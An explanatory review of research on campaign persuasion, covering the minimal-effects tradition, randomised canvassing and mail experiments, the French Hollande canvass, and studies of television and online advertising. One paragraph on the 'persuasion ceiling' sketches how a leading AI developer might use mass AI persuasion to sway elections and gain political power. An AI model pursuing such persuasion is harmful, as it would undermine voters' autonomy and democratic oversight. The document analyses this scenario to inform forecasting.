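# What small campaign effects show about the limits of mass persuasion

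## What does "minimal effects" mean, and how is persuasion measured?

In the study of elections, "minimal effects" is the finding that campaign messages, such as a canvasser's visit, a phone call, a leaflet or a television advertisement, change very few voters' choices. The idea comes from American research of the 1940s. Many political scientists abandoned it towards the end of the century, but randomised experiments with working campaigns have since revived it for general elections, in which parties compete for office. It does not cover primaries, where voters pick a party's candidate, or ballot measures, where they vote directly on a proposal. It also does not cover the wider influence of campaigns. A candidate may win by taking a popular position, and a campaign may teach people a lot or get them to vote, without its leaflets changing anyone's mind about whom to support.

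### From Erie County to the field experiment

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The county had about 43,000 inhabitants. Interviewers visited every fourth house in May, and from some 3,000 residents the researchers drew a panel of 600, whom they questioned up to seven times by November. Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* reports that the researchers also used three matched groups of 600 to check whether repeated interviews swayed the panel. Each group was questioned only once more during the campaign and gave much the same answers as the panel, so the repeated interviews had apparently had no effect.

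About half of the voters already knew in May whom they would support, before either party had chosen its nominee. Another 28 percent decided late, and 15 percent wavered and then returned to their original choice. Only 8 percent switched from one candidate to the other. In *The People's Choice*, the book that came out of the study, Lazarsfeld and his co-authors called this last change "conversion" and distinguished it from the reinforcement of a choice already made. They also described "activation", in which the campaign brings out a leaning that a voter's background would have predicted. Among the people whose wealth, religion and place of residence most strongly disposed them to the Republicans, 74 percent voted Republican; among those most strongly disposed to the Democrats, 83 percent voted Democratic.

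Mutz (2012), in *The Great Divide*, traces the minimal-effects conclusion to this study and adds that the few who switched had paid very little attention to political media, which makes it hard to credit the campaign with their conversion. (Her remark that only 8 percent ever changed their minds is a little loose, since it leaves out the waverers.)

Joseph Klapper, then at Columbia University, turned such results into a general account. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) reported that reinforcement had been about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a similar study of Elmira in 1948. He argued that people choose what to read and hear, remember and interpret it selectively, and tend to belong to groups whose members agree with them, so a message usually ends up confirming what they already thought. His 1960 book,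 *The Effects of Mass Communication*, became the standard statement of this view, though it did not dismiss media effects altogether. As Papacharissi summarises it, the book pointed towards indirect, slow effects that vary with psychological and social circumstances. Klapper (1963) noted that researchers had kept telling the public that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover", and that the public found them evasive.

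Mutz calls it a straw man to say, as textbooks often do, that scholars before the minimal-effects era believed the media had massive effects on opinion. In Mutz's account, academics between the wars feared propaganda, but hardly any claimed to have evidence of a large effect. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) tie the early findings of minimal effects to the America of the 1940s and early 1950s, when many people belonged to parties, churches and unions and the media system was not yet fully developed. If they are right, a result from 1940 may not hold for a public with different social ties and media.

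By the 1990s the finding had serious critics, who objected largely to its method. The usual test compared people who said they had seen a lot of the campaign with people who said they had seen little. Iyengar and Simon, in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, pointed out how inaccurate such reports are. In one set of experiments, more than half of the participants could not recall an advertisement about thirty minutes after researchers had shown it to them. Random error of this kind biases the estimated effect of exposure towards zero. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, corrected for it in data from the 1980 presidential campaign and found several strong effects, especially for network television news.

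Mutz is unconvinced, partly because answers about vote choice are as noisy as answers about exposure. That argument is weak, since random noise in the outcome makes an estimate less precise but doesn't pull it towards zero. Her better argument is that surveys with equally unreliable measures do find that people learn from the media, so the measures cannot be useless.

Another objection, which Mutz attributes to the political scientist John Zaller, is that both sides may persuade on a huge scale and cancel each other out. On this view, even in an election where nobody seems to move, a party that stopped advertising could lose by a landslide.

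Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and put their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice at zero. The simple explanation that opposing campaigns cancel each other out cannot account for this result, because the experimenters chose at random which voters received the extra message. An opponent who does not know which voters were chosen cannot aim a reply at them alone, so both groups hear the opponent, but only the chosen group hears the extra message.

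### How an experiment measures persuasion

A field experiment, meaning a randomised trial in real life, typically starts with a list of voters whom a campaign wants to persuade. Researchers split the list at random, and the campaign contacts one group but not the other, which is the control group. Because the split is random, the two groups are similar on average in everything else, including party loyalty, interest in politics and how much other advertising they see. A later difference in their votes therefore estimates the effect of the contact. The Erie County study had no such comparison because the whole county lived through the same campaign.

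The ballot is secret, so researchers can't look up how each person voted. Some randomise whole precincts and use the official count. Others survey individuals, who may say what they think the canvasser wants to hear. For that reason, Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation enrolled voters by mail in online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, and its canvassers visited separately.

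The natural unit for the result is the percentage point. If 50 percent of the control group and 51 percent of the contacted group vote for a candidate, the effect is one point, or one voter in a hundred. Some studies instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary from person to person, so that results on different scales can be compared. For a yes-or-no choice, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share who say yes. In an evenly split race that gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations, and 0.1 standard deviations equals five points. The conversion is only approximate when the original scale was a set of survey questions about a candidate. A one-point rise on a 100-point scale of agreement is different from a one-point rise in vote share, because everyone may have agreed slightly more without anyone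 changing their vote.

Campaigns never reach everybody on their list, and this creates two different answers to the question of how large an effect was. Suppose a campaign assigns 10,000 voters to a visit and its canvassers reach 3,000 of them. Suppose also that the visit raises the candidate's support by one point among the people reached. That is 30 extra supporters. Spread over all 10,000 it comes to 0.3 points:

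intent-to-treat effect = share reached × effect among the contacted = 0.3 × 1 point = 0.3 points

The intent-to-treat effect, 0.3 points, measures what a campaign gains from sending canvassers to everyone on such a list. The effect among the contacted, one point, is closer to what most people mean by the power of a conversation. Confusing the two here would misstate the result by a factor of more than three.

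To find the second number, researchers can divide the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people reached, assuming that an unanswered knock changes nobody's vote. Or they can send canvassers to both groups, with a persuasive script for one and an unrelated "placebo" script for the other, and compare only the people who came to the door. Kalla and Broockman used the placebo method in their own experiments. Comparing the 3,000 with the 7,000 whom the canvassers missed would not work, because people who are at home and open the door differ from people who do not.

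The choice of method matters because small effects are hard to detect. If the example included a control group of 10,000 and the researchers learned how everyone voted, chance alone would still give the difference between the groups a standard error of about 0.7 points in an evenly split race. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and if researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true effect. Around an estimate of 0.3 points, the interval would run from roughly −1.1 to 1.7, which is consistent with both a campaign that has no effect and one that wins a close race. Each group would need more than 210,000 voters for the interval to just exclude zero. A placebo script would reduce that to about 19,000 people reached in each group, or about 64,000 doors per group. Asking people before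 the canvass whom they support reduces the number further, since earlier preferences explain most of the variation in later ones. Pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis, with more weight on the precise ones, also makes small effects easier to detect.

A finding of "no significant effect" rules out large effects only if the confidence interval around zero is narrow. Many early field experiments on persuasion had wide intervals, so their null results ruled out very little.

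Survey experiments are cheaper and usually more precise than field experiments. Researchers recruit participants, show a random half of them a message inside a questionnaire, and ask for their opinions. Nearly everyone assigned to see the message does, and they usually answer the questions immediately afterward, without hearing from the other side. These conditions make survey experiments good for comparing messages but a poor guide to how people will vote on election day. Kalla and Broockman suggest that timing is one reason survey experiments often find effects where field experiments do not: most survey experiments take place outside a campaign or long before election day, so the effect has no time to decay before it is measured. Many also ask about issues, on which people may be easier to persuade than on candidates.

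Most field experiments measure a marginal effect, which is the effect of one more contact with the rest of the campaign held fixed. The total effect of a campaign, compared with no campaign at all, could be larger. A voter who has already thrown away a hundred leaflets may ignore the next one even if the first few mattered. Or twenty contacts might each shift support by a tenth of a point, which would make two points if the effects simply added up, but no single experiment of ordinary size would detect any of them. Kalla and Broockman doubt that saturation explains their own canvassing results, because the vast majority of voters in those races had received no other persuasive visit. But they accept that tiny effects could accumulate, and they propose that a party randomise its entire strategy across legislative districts to find out. Zaller's tug-of-war also remains possible, because an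 experiment on one extra leaflet cannot show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

A campaign can gain votes without changing anyone's preference by getting its existing supporters to turn out, which is called mobilisation. The evidence for mobilisation is much firmer than the evidence for persuasion. In North Carolina in 2016, Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation raised turnout by about two points among the voters it canvassed. The researchers' best estimate is that the same canvassers would have produced fewer net votes if they had spent the time on persuasion.

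Converting someone who would have voted for the opponent adds two votes to a candidate's lead, because the opponent also loses one, while turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home adds one. Raising turnout by two percentage points among 1,000 supporters therefore widens the lead by 20 votes, as much as converting ten out of 1,000 opposing voters. Mobilisation is limited, however, by the number of supporters who would otherwise stay at home. It can also be mistaken for persuasion in precinct results, since both raise the candidate's share of the vote.

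### The persuasion ceiling

All these methods measure how particular messages affected particular voters. They don't measure the persuasion ceiling, which is the largest shift that any message could cause in a given public under given conditions. The same people might have a low ceiling in the last week of a presidential race, when party labels are on the ballot and both sides' arguments are everywhere, and a much higher one in a primary. Nobody can observe a ceiling directly. If the best message anyone has tried moves one voter in a hundred, the ceiling is at least one point, but it could be twenty. Small effects could mean that the public is hard to persuade or that the messages were mediocre, and Kalla and Broockman leave open that campaigns could find better ones.

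This gap in knowledge matters for forecasts about AI because some people expect a developer with a large lead over its rivals to turn that lead into political power by persuasion. An AI system could exceed the best that human campaigns have managed so far, though not a ceiling defined in this way. If campaigns already work close to the ceiling, a system that argues far better than any canvasser would gain its developer little in a general election, and the developer would need another route to power. If campaigns fall far short of the ceiling, the same system might sway an election before anyone else had found a way to counter it. AI could also change the conditions, for instance by holding long conversations with millions of people whom no campaign could afford to visit, and a ceiling inferred from leaflets and doorstep talks would then be the wrong one to use.

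## Do canvassing, calls and mail change votes?

In the last two months before an American election between a Republican and a Democrat, a visit, phone call or leaflet changes few votes, and perhaps none. Most of the evidence comes from 49 studies that Kalla and Broockman assembled, 40 existing and nine new. Their average effect is close to zero, but the studies cover very different campaigns, and some of the estimates are less precise than the average suggests.

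### The 40 existing studies

Kalla and Broockman started from a list in an earlier article on methods, sent it to several academic mailing lists, and asked the researchers behind most of the studies what was missing. They included published and unpublished studies of canvassing, calls, mail, leaflets, television and online advertising in US elections, provided the studies had a control group. Most were randomised trials. The rest used natural experiments and similar designs, in which something other than a researcher determined who got the message. When researchers had reported effects in subgroups they had not named in advance, Kalla and Broockman used the average for everyone, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find an effect by chance.

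American universities cannot legally intervene in candidate elections, so real campaigns chose the voters and the messages. The results therefore reflect what campaigns do in practice.

The existing studies contain 29 estimates of the effect of contact in the last two months of a general election. The average effect is 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800 comes from this average, and the most optimistic reading, 1 in 175, comes from the top of the interval, allowing for rounding. Both figures combine all kinds of contact and exclude the new canvassing experiments.

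Only two of the 29 estimates differed significantly from zero, about as many as chance would produce. Experiments that randomised whole precincts and used official results averaged −0.02 points, so unreliable survey answers don't explain the null result. Kalla and Broockman also heard of at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up. Including them would presumably have pulled the average closer to zero.

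The narrow interval, however, depends heavily on a single mail experiment. Alan Gerber, a political scientist at Yale, randomised mail by ward in a race for the US House, and the standard error was a quarter of a point. Under ordinary precision weighting, that experiment carries about 70 percent of the weight. Kalla and Broockman note that Gerber described the incumbent's challenger as a "very weak opponent". The challenger did not actively campaign, so the race is a poor guide to hard-fought ones. Recalculated from the published estimates without this experiment, the average effect is about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That is still small and consistent with zero, but the upper bound becomes about 1 voter in 80.

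### Nine new studies with Working America

The existing evidence was weakest on personal contact, which turnout research had suggested would work best. Eight studies of late canvassing and calls found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could have been between a five-point loss and a one-point gain.

To fill the gap, Kalla and Broockman worked as unpaid advisers to Working America, which is affiliated with the AFL-CIO union federation and pays canvassers to campaign, usually for Democrats. In 2015 and 2016 they and Working America ran seven randomised experiments and two non-randomised studies that compared canvassed and uncanvassed voters over time.

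Working America first listed voters it thought persuadable, and its polling division invited them to a paid online survey that did not mention Working America. Half of those who took part were assigned a persuasive visit and half a placebo visit. The placebo visit was about Social Security cuts in Philadelphia, for example, and about health insurance in Washington State. A few days later, the polling division surveyed the people the canvassers had reached again, and sent them gift cards to keep the response rate up.

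Following the persuasive script, the canvasser first asked which issue the voter found most urgent and which candidate the voter preferred. The canvasser then described Working America as independent of the parties and argued for its candidate on the issue the voter had named. According to the scripts that Kalla and Broockman reprint for Philadelphia and Washington, voters who already favoured the main opponent heard only a sentence or two before the canvasser left. The averages therefore include some people who heard hardly any argument.

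For each race, Kalla and Broockman combined answers about vote choice and about liking the candidates into one index, measured in standard deviations. They halved the results to approximate percentage points of support.

Four of the experiments, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, measured opinion in the two months before the 2016 election. Their pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020.

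| Contact within two months of a general election | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, existing studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| New randomised experiments only | −0.25 | −2.2 to 1.7 |
| Personal contact, existing and new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| Impersonal contact (mail, leaflets, television, online), existing studies | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |

The new experiments made the evidence on late personal contact about nine times as precise, but it still cannot exclude an effect of 1.5 percentage points. For personal contact as a whole, the confidence interval includes an effect as large as one conversion for every 60 people reached. At that rate, if canvassers reached three in ten voters on their list, the average effect across the whole list would be half a percentage point, which matters only in a close race.

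The estimate of 0.58 is probably too high. It includes two results for leaflets about the North Carolina governor's race. Canvassers handed these over at the end of their visits without arguing for the candidate. Kalla and Broockman say in a footnote that they left such results out of this average, but their chart of the individual estimates shows them. Without the leaflets, the published estimates average about 0.1 points, with an interval from roughly −1.1 to 1.3.

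### Early effects that fade

Kalla and Broockman expected contact to work better early in a campaign, before news coverage and opposing arguments had reached most voters, but they expected the effect to fade. Four studies found an early effect and measured it again later. Three of them also tested similar contact close to the election. In the table, standard errors are in brackets and all figures are percentage points.

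| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Washington State legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

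The mail experiment, by David Doherty and Scott Adler, covered three competitive state senate races. Mailers sent in August raised support for the Republican candidates by three points within days, and by October the effect had gone. The same mailers had no detectable effect when they first went out in October. (Kalla and Broockman give the late estimate as 1.1 points in their appendix, not 1.6, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

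In Texas, Governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomise its television advertising in January, about ten months before the general election. The advertisements raised Perry's support by about five points, but the gain disappeared within a week. Forgetting is a more natural explanation than the approaching election, which cannot explain such a quick fade. The estimate from late in the Texas campaign is weaker evidence because it comes mostly from comparing media markets as the campaign increased its spending at different rates.

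Canvassers in Ohio gained nearly six points for the Democratic Senate candidate between late August and early September 2016, but the gain was undetectable by election day. Later canvassing by the same organisation had no measurable effect on the Senate race, even at first. The difference between the effects of early and late canvassing was statistically significant.

Other results fit the timing theory less well. The same conversations in Ohio covered the presidential race, where the early effect was 0.01 standard deviations, or half a point. An experiment in May and June, when the theory most clearly predicts an effect, found an equally small one for the Senate race. The three early results from Ohio average about two points, which is not significantly different from zero. The average of 11 early estimates in the existing studies, 2.1 points, is not significant either, with an interval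 from −0.2 to 4.5. It rises to 3.2 points and becomes clearly positive only without a 2014 Texas experiment that tested seven kinds of advertising. The canvassers in Washington State visited six or seven weeks before the election, within the two-month window in which Kalla and Broockman expect no effect.

Chance may also account for some of the decline. A large first result is probably partly luck, so a second measurement will tend to be lower even if nobody's opinion has changed. The drop in Texas is probably too steep to explain this way, but the drops in Ohio and Washington are not. There is good evidence that early gains rarely last, but the evidence that contact produces them at all is weaker and varies from race to race.

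Either way, a campaign can learn little about the November vote from a poll taken a week after a successful canvass in August.

### Where contact did change votes

Working America's largest effect came in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where party labels did not separate the candidates. Six weeks before the vote, its canvassers spoke to voters about Jim Kenney. A week later, Kenney's support was about 11 points higher among those who had heard the persuasive script than in the placebo group. Only 194 of the 419 people canvassed answered the follow-up survey, and the interval around the estimate runs from about 2 to 20 points. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still nine points but no longer significant. Kalla and Broockman report that this later estimate shrinks to about one and a half points without the statistical adjustment for voters' earlier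 opinions. The experiment therefore shows that the canvassers could persuade voters, but not whether the effect lasted.

Earlier studies of primaries found an average effect of 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman describe this as a clear effect, although the interval for the average runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The evidence on ballot measures is firmer, with an average effect of 3.2 points and an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Twelve of the 23 estimates come from a single ballot guide that a campaign mailed to Oregon voters in 2008. The guide moved votes by roughly two or three points on measures about crime, taxes and teachers' pay, but had no clear effect on two uncontested measures about redistricting dates and who could vote in school board elections.

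A comparison within North Carolina supports the same conclusion. At the end of their 2016 visits, canvassers gave people leaflets that also endorsed a judge running for the state Supreme Court, a race in which the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Support for the judge rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or about nine points. The same visits did not change support for the presidential and Senate candidates, even though the canvassers had argued for them aloud. People may still have had the leaflet at hand when they answered the survey, so nine points probably overstates the effect on actual votes.

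Contact sometimes worked in partisan races too. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group that had asked voters for their views in advance. Many supporters of abortion rights were unaware that the Republican senator did not consistently share their position. The group sent them three pieces of mail correcting this and phoned them. Among those contacted, 64.4 percent supported the Democrat, compared with 60.5 percent in the control group. This 3.9-point gain required an incumbent out of step with the state on an issue that voters cared about and understood. The group also had to know each recipient's opinion, and most voters don't answer surveys.

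Working America tried to find persuadable voters by experiment. It looked at which kinds of people had responded to its early canvassing in 2016, then sent canvassers back to similar voters. In the North Carolina governor's race, its leaflets attacked the Republican incumbent over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The leaflets appeared to move Black voters towards the Democrat and white voters away, which nobody at Working America had predicted. The organisation then dropped many white voters from its list. When gains and losses like these cancel out, the average effect is near zero, but a campaign that learns who responds favourably can focus on those voters.

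In Ohio, support for Hillary Clinton rose by 2.75 points among the targeted voters, just enough to be statistically significant. There was no significant effect in the Ohio Senate race or the two North Carolina races that the canvassers discussed. Since the targeted canvassing was not randomised, these figures are also valid only if support among canvassed and uncanvassed voters would otherwise have changed by the same amount on average.

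Kalla and Broockman are more optimistic in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, where they credit the targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in a presidential race and 9.3 in a Senate race in another state. The first number is about twice the difference between the targeted and untargeted results in Ohio, so they probably counted each convert as two votes. The second is hard to reconcile with their article, in which targeted canvassing in North Carolina's Senate race gained 2.5 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.4.

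Kalla and Broockman also found no consistent effect on independents, though targeting them would be a cheaper strategy. In one experiment they included, a candidate for county office gained about 21 points by knocking on doors in person. The uncertainty interval ran from almost zero to 41 points, and a candidate can visit only a small part of an electorate.

### What the American experiments leave open

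Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the null results. The organisation that failed to move presidential votes had large effects in Philadelphia, and its 2016 turnout drive in North Carolina did 43 percent better than earlier research would have predicted.

But nearly all the experiments tested the effect of one additional contact on voters who already receive many. On election day in 2016, Kalla and Broockman asked 5,446 people what kinds of campaign contact they remembered. About 93 percent recalled television advertising and 54 percent recalled mail, but only 26 percent recalled in-person contact. Saturation is therefore a plausible explanation for the null results on mail and advertising, but a less convincing one for visits. Among people whom Working America had certainly visited, only 38 percent remembered any in-person contact, which may mean the conversations made little impression.

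The new evidence also comes mostly from one organisation and one unusual election. Clinton and Trump were both very well known by the autumn of 2016, so a doorstep conversation could add little to what voters had already heard. Television and online advertising take most of the money in American campaigns, yet Kalla and Broockman had few good studies of either. None of the experiments varied a candidate's character, policies or overall message, which may matter much more than an extra reminder of them.

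The scripts were also conventional. Kalla and Broockman note that early turnout experiments also found small effects for some kinds of contact, until researchers applied ideas from psychology and got much larger ones. They think persuasion might improve in the same way.

### Five million doors in France

The largest experiment on canvassing produced a different result. In *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), the Harvard economist Vincent Pons studied François Hollande's 2012 campaign for the French presidency, in which Socialist volunteers knocked on five million doors. Hollande won the second round by 51.6 percent to 48.4, and Pons estimated that the visits supplied a quarter of that margin, or about 0.8 percentage points.

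The campaign was big enough to randomise by precinct, which let Pons use official vote counts instead of surveys. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts Hollande's gain at 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. Turnout did not change, and right-wing candidates lost about as much as Hollande gained, so the visits seem to have changed people's choices and not just brought out supporters. Party labels were present and the election was only weeks away, conditions in which the American studies find almost no effect.

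Pons divided the country into 3,260 territories and randomised precincts within each, but canvassers followed the assignment in only about a quarter of the territories. J-PAL bases its figures on those 791 territories, which contained about five million voters. Across all 3,260, none of the estimated effects is significant. Leaving out the other territories is defensible, because an experiment cannot measure much where canvassers ignored the assignment. But local organisers who followed instructions may also have run better campaigns, so the gain may have been smaller elsewhere.

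The visits also appear to have had a lasting effect, though accounts differ on its size. In *Winning votes, one conversation at a time* (2018), an interview with the American Economic Association, Pons says that almost all of the effect persisted at the parliamentary elections a month later and that about half remained in 2014. J-PAL's summary lists gains of 0.94 and 0.73 points for the two rounds of the parliamentary elections and 0.37 for the 2014 European election. Measured against the earlier 3.24 and 2.75 points, the decline would be much faster. The summary may be mixing intent-to-treat effects with effects among the people visited, which would make the later gains look too small by comparison. On either account, some of the effect lasted beyond the campaign, unlike in Ohio or Texas.

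Pons attributes the effect to novelty. French parties had rarely canvassed on this scale, and people were surprised to find a volunteer at the door. In the interview with the AEA, Pons suggests that the visits signalled a well-organised candidate who cared what voters thought, whereas Americans are used to canvassers and want to end the conversation. Pons helped to run the canvass and had expected it to work by raising turnout among left-wing voters. His explanation is plausible but untested, and if it is right, the effect should weaken as canvassing spreads. J-PAL reports that door-to-door campaigning has since become widespread in France, so repeating the experiment there would be a good test.

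Experiments on single contacts also leave out much of what happens during a campaign. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) used surveys to examine the combined effect of all the information voters receive. Pons told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that 72 percent of people in such surveys could correctly predict their own vote 60 days before an election, and 89 percent the day before. Many voters evidently settle their choice in the period when American canvassing seems to do nothing. The surveys can't show whether news, debates, talk among friends or something else settled it.

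Later work on turnout supports the idea that contact does less when an election is already getting a lot of attention. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* (Mann and Haenschen, 2024) re-analysed 240 American field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and text messages, and found consistently smaller effects on turnout in midterm and presidential elections than in quieter ones. *Getting the Message Out* (Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues) likewise found that the effect of mail depended strongly on whether the election was a primary. Neither meta-analysis measured whom people voted for. If persuasion follows the same pattern, the near-zero results from 2016 come from about the least favourable conditions a canvasser could face, and the same visit might do more in a local race that few people are following.

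## Do television and online advertisements change votes?

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television and online advertising, but other research fills much of that gap. One more advertisement in a presidential race changes almost no votes, while a large advantage in television advertising sustained for two months seems to gain a candidate a few tenths of a percentage point. The same advantage has a larger effect in races for less prominent offices.

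### One advertisement at a time

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling firm YouGov supplied a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch either one or two of that week's most prominent campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then answered a short survey. The researchers pooled the results of the 59 small experiments, which all had the same design.

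On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.020), equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving one step. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.1.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign that these small averages concealed large effects on some viewers or from some advertisements, though much of the theory of persuasion predicts such differences. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and advertisements from outside groups did no better than those from the candidates. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans. The seven advertisements that ran in more than one week of the study worked about equally well each time.

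Two results are partial exceptions. In one of the two analyses of vote choice, the effect fell by 0.9 points a month as the election approached, which fits Kalla and Broockman's view that late contact has less effect. And Democrats who saw pro-Democratic advertisements became 2.7 points more likely to support the Democrat (standard error 0.8), which looks more like the reinforcement Klapper described than conversion. Republicans showed no such pattern, but the study was a poor test of Trump's own advertising because, counting repeats, it included 30 attacks on Trump and only three advertisements promoting him.

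The claim that effects hardly vary is also weaker for votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimate that the true effects on vote choice have a standard deviation of two points. If so, the range within two standard deviations of the average runs from about −3 to almost 5 points, and a campaign that could identify its best advertisements would gain a lot. The estimate may be mostly noise, since a formal test could not rule out that all the advertisements had the same effect (P = 0.07). A similar test across groups of viewers was first published with a P value of 0.96, which suggested almost no variation. *Errata*, a later list of eight corrections that leave the study's conclusions unchanged, gives the correct value as 0.0961. Campaigns that test many versions before airing one, as clients of the firm Swayable do, are relying on such differences being real.

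The weekly results also show how published research can mislead. The largest estimate, from the week of 31 October, was 0.43 points on the favourability scale, almost nine times the average. With samples of this size, chance will produce a few such results. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a handful of large effects and tried to explain why those advertisements had worked in those weeks.

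Like other survey experiments, these probably overstate the effect an advertisement would have at home, because nearly all participants watched it and were questioned right afterward. Between 91 and 96 percent of those shown a campaign advertisement reported having seen one. But the experiments measured the effect of one or two viewings, and a voter in a contested state may see hundreds.

### Online advertising in the field

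In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used official vote counts instead of survey answers. In the last two weeks before the 2018 congressional elections, a Democratic-leaning group ran two advertisements about gun control on Facebook and Instagram in four Florida districts. The researchers randomised which of 210 ZIP codes received them, then compared the results in 853 voting precincts. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

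This null result is weak evidence of how well each advertisement worked, because people saw so few of them. The group spent $60,000 and bought 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. Four congressional districts have roughly three million residents, and only half of the ZIP codes received the campaign, so there was less than one such view per person in those ZIP codes. Only about 118,000 views lasted to the end.

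Coppock, Green and Porter also combined their result with three earlier experiments on digital advertising, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled estimate is a gain of 0.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the effect is probably positive but could be zero. More than half the weight comes from one experiment with Christian Democrat advertisements in Berlin in 2016, and the four campaigns differed greatly in how much advertising each voter saw.

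*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested far more advertising than studies that use only small amounts. It quotes a pollster who compared those studies to a health trial in which one group eats a single potato chip and the other eats none. Over the eight months before the 2020 election, Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on online advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the advertising from a random group of voters. The people it reached each had an advertisement appear on their screen 754 times on average.

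The researchers could look up who had voted, but not how they voted. Across almost two million people, the programme lowered turnout by 0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the 0.7-point difference between them is narrowly significant (P = 0.036). The researchers decided to compare these groups after seeing data on early voting, though before seeing the final turnout, so this difference calls for some caution.

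These are intent-to-treat effects, averaged over the whole target group, but Facebook could match only about 60 percent of that group to accounts. If the matching was accurate, the effect among the people contacted would be about two-thirds larger, which is still small for 754 impressions. Many of those impressions were also brief, as only 53 percent of the videos played in view for at least two seconds.

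The gain in votes from higher turnout was even smaller. Biden leaners had modelled Trump support scores between 30 and 40 out of 100. If those scores are roughly accurate probabilities, about a third of the extra voters would have chosen Trump, so a 0.4-point rise in turnout adds only about 0.1 net votes for Biden per 100 people. The programme may also have changed the minds of people who were going to vote anyway, but that effect can't be measured from turnout records. The results also leave out everyone over 55, because Acronym had not kept a full list of the people it targeted.

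Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects for advertisements meant to discourage voting. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, they recorded the Facebook advertisements that volunteers saw before the 2016 election and matched the volunteers to turnout records. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who had seen a suppression advertisement than among similar people who had not. Among non-white voters in counties with a non-white majority in battleground states, the gap was 17 points.

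However, the advertisers chose their targets rather than assigning the advertisements at random, and they may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, but the gap was not statistically significant when they compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political advertisements, or when they compared it with people who had seen none. A 17-point effect from a few Facebook advertisements would also be far larger than the effects found in randomised studies. The study is a reason to test suppression messages separately, but it doesn't establish that they work this well.

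### Removing the advertisements

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements, whereas most experiments add advertising to a campaign already under way. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, the researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of a random subset with non-political ones. The average Facebook user in the control group saw political advertisements 132 times during those weeks.

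Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarisation, opinion of Trump or the balance of votes between Trump and Biden. For the vote balance, the confidence interval excludes effects larger than 2.7 net votes per 100 people. (Allcott and colleagues write 0.027 "percentage points", but the figure is evidently a proportion.) Support for Trump rose in a separate group that lost only the advertisements targeted with campaigns' own lists of voters. But that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political advertisements produced no similar rise.

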